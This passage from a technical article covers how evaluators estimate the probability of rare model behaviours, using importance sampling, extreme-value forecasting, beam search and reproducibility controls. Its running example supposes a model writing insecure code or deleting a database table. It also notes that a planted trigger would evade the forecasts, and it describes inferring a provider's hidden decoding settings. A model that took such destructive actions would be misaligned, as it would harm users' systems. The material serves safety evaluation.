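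The method requires access to the model's probabilities and a text to score, and it measures the probability of that exact text only. In the database-query example, scoring C1 gives the full probability of deleting the table, because there is only one way to write the deletion. Scoring A1 gives 0.20 for an insecure lookup, but the true probability is 0.5 because the lookup can be written in other ways. For a long program with thousands of equivalent versions, the score of any one version could underestimate the behaviour's total probability by many orders of magnitude. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes the same problem with sentences that give the same instructions in a different order, where a test for one misses the other.

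They also score a single revealing keyword, given all the text before it. This usually gives a higher number, but it assumes that the model has already written the earlier text. If that text has a probability of 0.001 and the keyword then has a probability of 0.9, the score is 0.9, even though the model would write both less than once in a thousand runs. Their most realistic measure is to sample repeatedly and count how often the behaviour appears, which again takes a lot of compute.

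### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) study ways to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The model in their experiments always outputs its most probable next token, so the randomness comes from the prompt, and they estimate how often a random prompt produces a particular token. This is different from the probability that sampling from one prompt produces a bad program, but an evaluator preparing for many users needs to know about both.

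The experiments used small models with one, two or four layers and eight kinds of random input, including strings of Python tokens. Running about 4.3 billion inputs gave the true probabilities. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 model calls, few enough that plain sampling would almost always miss the rare behaviour.

One family of methods, importance sampling, draws prompts from a different distribution that makes the rare output more common and then corrects for the change. If p(x) is a prompt's original probability and q(x) its probability under the new distribution, each prompt that produces the output counts as

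p(x) / q(x)

instead of 1. Suppose that the output appears only for one prompt, which has an original probability of one in a million. If the new distribution draws this prompt half the time, each success counts as 0.000002, and the average over all draws is 0.000001, as it should be.

The hard part is finding prompts to favour. Wu and Hilton use gradients, which show how a change to the prompt would affect the score of the target token. If the search finds no prompt that works, the estimate is zero. Their extreme example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is designed to be impossible to reverse, so nobody could find an input that produces a given hash, although it is easy to say how probable each hash is.

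The other approach can estimate the probability of a target token without finding a prompt that produces it. It records the network's internal activations, the numbers it computes along the way, for a set of random prompts. It then splits each prompt's activations into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 prompts yield about 4.3 billion artificial cases. The estimate is the share of these cases that would produce the target token. This assumes that the two parts vary independently.

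Importance sampling gave the best estimates, and both approaches did better than plain sampling. But many of the raw estimates were zero, which Wu and Hilton's scoring formula cannot handle, so they adjusted all the estimates before scoring, using a curve fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those true probabilities in practice. They also find that recombining activations tends to overestimate rare events, because uncorrelated parts need not be independent.

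Parulekar and Liu propose estimating the probability of a rare event in stages. If a tenth of random activations pass a first threshold, a tenth of those pass a second, and so on through five thresholds, the estimate is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. No stage has to sample anything rarer than one in ten. At each stage, the method copies the activations that passed and varies them slightly. It relies on a fitted model of what activations normally look like, so the estimate can be wrong if that model is wrong.

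When overestimates and underestimates counted as equally bad, the new method was more accurate than recombination for the one-layer and four-layer models and about as accurate for the two-layer model. When underestimates counted as much worse, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate. An evaluator worried about a catastrophic failure may prefer that bias.

All of these experiments concern a single output token. A program that takes hundreds of random choices to generate is a much harder case. Wu and Hilton suggest that one could define a property such as "writes buggy code" by asking another model to judge the program, but they did not test this.

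### Forecasting from a small test

Jones and colleagues instead use extrapolation. For each prompt, they measure what they call the elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled output shows the behaviour. A few prompts usually have much higher probabilities than the rest and account for most of the risk. They track how the highest probability grows as the number of prompts increases.

They transform each probability p into a score:

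ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher score means a higher probability. Results from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggest that among the highest scores the logarithm of the share of prompts above a score falls along a straight line. If a and b describe that line, the score that one prompt in n exceeds satisfies

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in a small test, then use the fit to predict ψ for a larger n. Under this fit, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the best prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the best in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase, the best prompt in 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the best in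 100,000 about 1.7%.

They tested this on Anthropic's Claude models, using requests for dangerous information and questions about misaligned actions rather than code. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability among up to 90,000 prompts, and 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for theirs. Most of these tests scored a fixed output. A smaller experiment sampled 100 or 500 outputs per prompt, and the forecasts held up there too.

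The forecasts assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, so they would fail for a planted trigger that the test prompts never contain. They also depend heavily on which ten prompts score highest. Jones and colleagues simulated deployments at most a thousand times the size of the test, so extrapolating to billions of prompts assumes that the line stays straight well beyond that range.

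Rare behaviour can become likely over many prompts, even if no single prompt is unusually risky. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 0.001% chance of producing a destructive command, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

### What a beam can and cannot show

Beam search returns different programs with known probabilities, which suggests using it in place of sampling. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, do this to estimate how uncertain a model is about a short answer. The usual method samples several answers and measures how much they differ from the one given. For very short answers, 30% to 50% of the samples are duplicates. Fadeeva and colleagues use the answers in a beam and give each a weight equal to its share of the beam's total probability:

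wᵢ = pᵢ / Σ pⱼ

The same weights can estimate how often a model shows a behaviour. In the database-query example, where the true figures are 50% for the insecure lookup and 10% for deleting the table, they give:

| Beam width | Probability covered | Insecure lookup | Deletes the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 36% | 0% |
| 3 | 72% | 50% | 0% |
| 4 | 86% | 58% | 0% |
| 5 | 96% | 52% | 10% |

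At width 4, counting the programs without weighting them would put the insecure lookup at 75%, so the weights help. The figure of exactly 50% at width 3 is a coincidence.

Fadeeva and colleagues prove that a beam of M answers gives a smaller expected squared error than M random samples whenever it covers more than

1 − 1 / (2√M)

of the total probability. For ten answers, this is about 84%. A beam can also do better with less coverage if the answers outside it resemble those inside.

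A beam can have a smaller average error than sampling and still be worse at finding rare behaviour. At width 4, the condition for a smaller error is 75% coverage, and the beam in the example covers 86%. Its estimate for deleting the table is wrong by 10 percentage points, while an estimate from four samples has a standard error of 15 points. But the beam's estimate is zero on every run, whereas four samples include a deleted table 34% of the time, so an evaluator looking for the deletion would do better with sampling.

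The coverage condition is also hard to meet. Only 22.7% of the trivia questions in one dataset met it with ten answers, and beam search's practical advantage over sampling disappeared once answers reached about seven tokens. Most programs are far longer, so a beam covers only a tiny part of the total probability, and its weights describe only that part.

Beam search can establish that a model gives a particular program a particular probability. This is a lower bound on the probability of the behaviour, as in the memorisation tests, and it helps to plan a sampling run. If beam search finds a destructive program with a probability of 0.001, at most 2,995 plain samples are needed for a 95% chance of seeing that behaviour. If the program's probability is 10⁻¹², finding it proves little about what users will encounter. For these estimates, the evaluator has to use the sequence probability without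 a length correction and sample with the same temperature and truncation as the search.

A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, because it may have dropped the behaviour early. Cooper and colleagues describe a partial remedy, which is to add up the probability of everything the search drops that could still have led to a match. The behaviour's true probability is at most this total plus the probability of the matches found. In the database-query example, a beam of width 2 drops only the opening with probability 0.1, so if it examines every continuation of the other two and finds no deletion, the model deletes the table at most 10% of the time.

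Cooper and colleagues found that this upper limit is often too loose to be useful for longer outputs. Even a beam that kept 95% of its remaining probability at every step would cover only 0.6% of the total after 100 tokens, so the behaviour could still have a probability of up to 99.4%.

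## What evaluators can control, and whether results repeat

Adding up probabilities this way only works if the evaluator can see them. For their strongest models, the leading companies now restrict evaluators' access to probabilities, their choice of decoding rule, or both. The same request can also return a different program an hour later.

### What each decoding rule requires

An evaluator who sees only a model's outputs can send a prompt a hundred times and estimate how often the model writes insecure code, at least under the provider's own settings. To score a fixed program, the evaluator also needs the probability the model assigns to each token in that program.

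At every step, beam search needs the most probable next tokens, with their probabilities, for each of the k unfinished programs it has kept. An outside evaluator could get these from a provider that offered both log probabilities for the top few candidates at each step and prefilling, where the user writes the beginning of the model's answer and the model continues it. The evaluator could then send each unfinished program as a prefill, ask for one token, and do the pruning on their own computer. At width 5, a program of 100 tokens would take 496 requests, one for the first token and five for each of the other 99.

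With prefilling alone, the evaluator would have to estimate each distribution by sampling. A thousand draws for each unfinished program would take 496,000 requests and could still miss a token whose probability is 0.3%.

Without prefilling, the evaluator can paste the unfinished program into the prompt and ask the model to continue it, as Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* recommends for interrupted answers. But this changes the prompt, and the model may repeat a line, correct an earlier mistake or begin with an explanation. Multiplying the probabilities from these continuations therefore doesn't give the program's probability under the original prompt.

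### What providers allow in late 2026

The restrictions mostly affect reasoning models, which write out their working, usually hidden from the user, before they answer. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove temperature, top-p and log probabilities from a request unless reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks, is set to `none`. OpenAI's strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, does not offer `none`. Anthropic rejects non-default sampling settings on Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models.

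| Models | Temperature and top-p | Probabilities and prefilling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | not supported | no log probabilities |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | only with reasoning off | log probabilities only with reasoning off |
| Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5, Sonnet 5.5 | non-default values cause an error | prefilling causes an error |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | supported | prefilling causes an error |
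| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | supported | prefilling supported |

Anthropic is retiring its older models. The *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list 30 November 2026 as the retirement date for Sonnet 4.5. Haiku 4.5's successor, released in October, can return an error when a request uses prefilling or any of the sampling settings.

Google has changed how its models handle decoding settings, but the change is easier to miss. Google's *Content generation parameters* gives an example request for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash that sets the temperature to 0 and includes a seed, a number that fixes the random draws. Two later models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, accept requests that set the temperature or truncation but ignore the values, according to the software developer Schmalbach, who cites Google's migration guide. For the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*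 lists defaults of 1.0 for temperature, 0.95 for top-p and 64 for top-k, and Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* rules out prefilling.

It is worse for an evaluator if the software silently ignores a setting than if it returns an error. Suppose an evaluator requests temperature 0 in the database-query example, but the software samples with those defaults instead. The evaluator expects the same insecure lookup every time, but 40% of the programs are secure and 10% delete the table. A report that gives the temperature as 0 would then be wrong about how the programs were generated.

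When the provider fixes the decoding settings, outside evaluators can't repeat an older study that used a temperature of 0 or 0.2, and they can't raise the temperature to measure pass@100. They also can't turn off truncation to find out whether it excludes a behaviour or the behaviour is just rare.

Some features can change which model answers. With Anthropic's optional fallback, a request that Sonnet 5.5 declines as a cybersecurity risk goes to Sonnet 5. A security evaluation that leaves the fallback on could mix programs from both models, and Sonnet 5 would write most of the sensitive ones.

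### Beam search on open models

Evaluators who want beam search therefore need a model whose weights they can run. Hugging Face Transformers has it built in:

```python
model.generate(**inputs, num_beams=5, do_sample=False)
```

The last argument matters because many models come with a settings file that turns sampling on. With these models, an evaluator who sets only `num_beams` gets beam sampling instead of beam search. The library also applies length normalisation by default.

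vLLM, a popular program for serving models to many users, took beam search out of its core engine in 2024. A separate function now does the search from outside, much like the evaluator with 496 requests. It repeatedly asks the engine for one token and the log probabilities of the best 2k candidates.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same output

Greedy decoding often writes different programs for the same prompt, even though it has no random step. Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) sent each of 829 programming problems to ChatGPT several times for *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*. At the default temperature, the programs' test outputs never matched across requests for 76% of the problems in CodeContests, 51% in APPS and 48% in HumanEval. A temperature of 0 reduced the variation but didn't remove it.

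The explanation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result:

```python
(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3    # 0.6000000000000001
0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)    # 0.6
```

A language model adds up millions of such numbers for every token, often in 16-bit formats with much larger rounding errors. One of these formats, bfloat16, represents numbers near 12 in steps of 0.0625. The errors rarely matter when one token is far ahead, but they can change which token ranks first when two are almost tied. The model then chooses every later token based on different text. If this happened at one token in 2,000, a program of 1,000 tokens would have a 39% chance of changing. Beam search gives rounding errors more opportunities to change the output, because each pruning step can also have a near tie between the last program it keeps and the first it drops.

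Rounding errors can differ between runs because the computer doesn't always add numbers in the same order. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the software divides up the additions differently for different batch sizes, so a user's output can depend on how busy the server is. Many large models also contain a router, which sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. When two experts score almost equally, a rounding error can change which one receives the token, and this changes the calculation by more than the rounding error itself. In some systems each expert accepts only a limited number of tokens per batch, so other users' requests can displace a token from its expert even without a rounding error.

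In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman a thousand times at temperature 0 on Qwen3-235B, a large open mixture-of-experts model, and got 80 different texts. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

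The company then rewrote the main operations to add numbers in the same order at every batch size, which is called batch-invariant inference. With this change, all thousand outputs were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, it increased the time from 26 seconds to 42. vLLM and another serving program, SGLang, have since added modes based on this idea, so people who run their own models can largely fix the problem if they also keep the hardware and software the same. Users of a commercial service depend on the provider for this. Anthropic notes that temperature 0 never guaranteed identical outputs on its earlier models.

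Rounding differences matter most for evaluations that draw one program per prompt. If a secure and an insecure token are almost equally likely, two laboratories could run the same greedy test and report flaw rates of 0% and 100%. An estimate from hundreds of sampled programs would barely change, because rounding shifts each token's probability only slightly.

### Hidden reasoning and whole agent runs

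A reasoning model may make thousands of decoding decisions before the first token of the program. If r is the hidden reasoning and y the program, the probability of the program is a sum over everything the model might have thought first:

P(y | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(y | x, r)

Beam search over the reasoning and the program together can miss the most probable program, even with full access to the model. Suppose the model can reason in three ways, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first always leads to program A and the other two always lead to program B. A search for the most probable complete text finds the first line of reasoning and returns A, but users would see B 60% of the time.

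Reasoning effort has become the main control on these models. It changes how much the model writes before answering, so it doesn't replace temperature. Effort levels are not equivalent across models, and Anthropic warns that the same level produces a different amount of thinking on Sonnet 5.5 than on Sonnet 5. Hidden reasoning also counts towards the length limit, so an evaluator who keeps a limit that was enough for an older model may cut programs off and record the failures as a lack of ability.

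A coding agent reads files, runs commands and tests its work, and each result becomes part of the text it uses for its next decision. Suppose an agent opens the right file first 60% of the time, and then succeeds 90% of the time if it opened the right file and 20% of the time if it opened the wrong one. Its overall success rate is 62%. An evaluator who saved one run after the first step and repeated only the rest would measure either 90% or 20%, depending on which file that run opened. Evaluators therefore need to repeat entire runs and count each run as one sample, however many tokens it contains.

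Even with identical arithmetic, runs that call tools wouldn't be repeatable, because the tools vary too. With OpenAI's asynchronous tool calls, GPT-6 can continue reasoning while a command runs. If the command takes a second longer, its result arrives later in the text.

Outside evaluators may also be unable to restart a failed run from the middle to help find the decision that made it fail. Anthropic ties Sonnet 5.5's hidden reasoning to the account that produced it. If an evaluator sends that reasoning back from another account, the request still succeeds but the software drops the reasoning, so the evaluator would unknowingly test the model on a different text. On Claude Fable 5.2, changing an earlier message and then sending back reasoning from a later turn causes an error.

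### Working out a hidden decoding rule

An evaluator can sometimes infer a decoding rule that a provider doesn't disclose. Naseh, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models*, identified greedy decoding, beam search and the common sampling rules almost perfectly from a service's outputs, and estimated their settings. This cost between $0.80 and $40 for four versions of GPT-3. They needed the model's own probabilities for the top two tokens, and they tested decoding rules they set up themselves rather than those of a company's real service.

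A simple calculation shows why two tokens can be enough to find the temperature. Suppose the model gives them probabilities p₁ and p₂, and they appear in the outputs with frequencies f₁ and f₂. Temperature raises the ratio of the probabilities to the power 1/T, so

T = ln(p₁ / p₂) / ln(f₁ / f₂)

In the database-query example, the first two openings have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4. If they appear 59.5% and 38.1% of the time, the temperature T is 0.5. Truncation doesn't affect this result as long as it keeps both tokens, because rescaling leaves their ratio unchanged. Estimating T from a thousand draws would give a standard error of about 0.07.

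Other decoding rules can be inferred from different patterns in the output. If a step has hundreds of reasonable options but only 40 different tokens ever appear, the service probably uses top-k sampling with k = 40. If repeated runs always give the same output, the service probably uses greedy decoding or beam search, and a token that the model ranked second suggests beam search. A provider can make its decoding settings harder to infer. The countermeasure Naseh and colleagues tested shifted the estimates of temperature and the top-p threshold by 0.1 on average.

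The method is most useful today for checking companies that host open models, because the evaluator can run the same weights to get the probabilities and compare them with the hosted outputs. The method works poorly on closed reasoning models, which don't supply the probabilities and whose visible tokens depend on reasoning that outsiders can't see.

Watermarks complicate both inference and ordinary sampling. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes replacing the usual random numbers with ones that depend on a secret key and the preceding few words. Unlike the "green token" method, this is meant to leave the model's token probabilities unchanged. But repeated runs of one prompt often share the same preceding words. In the extreme case, where the key and those words fully determine the choice, a token with a probability of 0.3 would appear in every run or in none. A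 hundred runs would then provide much less information than a hundred independent samples.

Real watermarks may be more random than that. Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, describes Claude's as a sampling procedure biased towards tokens with favourable scores. Anthropic expects the watermark to have a negligible effect on code, where there is often only one suitable token. However, Anthropic tested the quality of the text, and evaluators need to know how much repeated runs vary. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, changing the temperature on Sonnet 4.6 may also switch off the watermark, so a comparison of temperatures on that model may change two things at once.

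### What a report needs to state

A model's name may not identify a fixed version. OpenAI offers snapshots that do, but its *GPT-6 Astra* lists only the undated name `gpt-6-astra`. Evaluators should therefore record the dates of their runs and keep the raw outputs, which also lets others count them in different ways. The table lists the other details readers need.

| What to report | What can go wrong without it |
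|---|---|
| Decoding rule, temperature and truncation, and whether the provider applied them | In the database-query example, the model deletes the table in 10% of runs with plain sampling and in none with a top-p threshold of 0.9. |
| Beam width, stopping rule, length correction and any randomness | Changing only the stopping rule moved a summarisation score from 33.1 to 34.4. |
| Length limit, stop strings and reasoning effort | A correct program may be cut off and count as a failure. |
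| Number of programs per prompt and how one was chosen | CodeLlama-7B did better with beam search when it had one attempt and slightly better with sampling when it had five. |
| What the percentage is a share of, including how duplicates and refusals count | The SVEN defence gained 18.3 points or 3.1 points from the same outputs, depending on the measure. |
| Constraints, test feedback, watermarks and fallback models | A filter can hide every insecure program that the model writes, and a fallback can add programs from another model. |
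| Hardware, software versions and any batch-invariant mode | A near tie can turn a flaw rate of 0% into 100% under greedy decoding. |
| For agents, the tools, the number of complete runs and the attempts allowed in each | Repeating only the end of one run could give 90% or 20% when the true success rate is 62%. |
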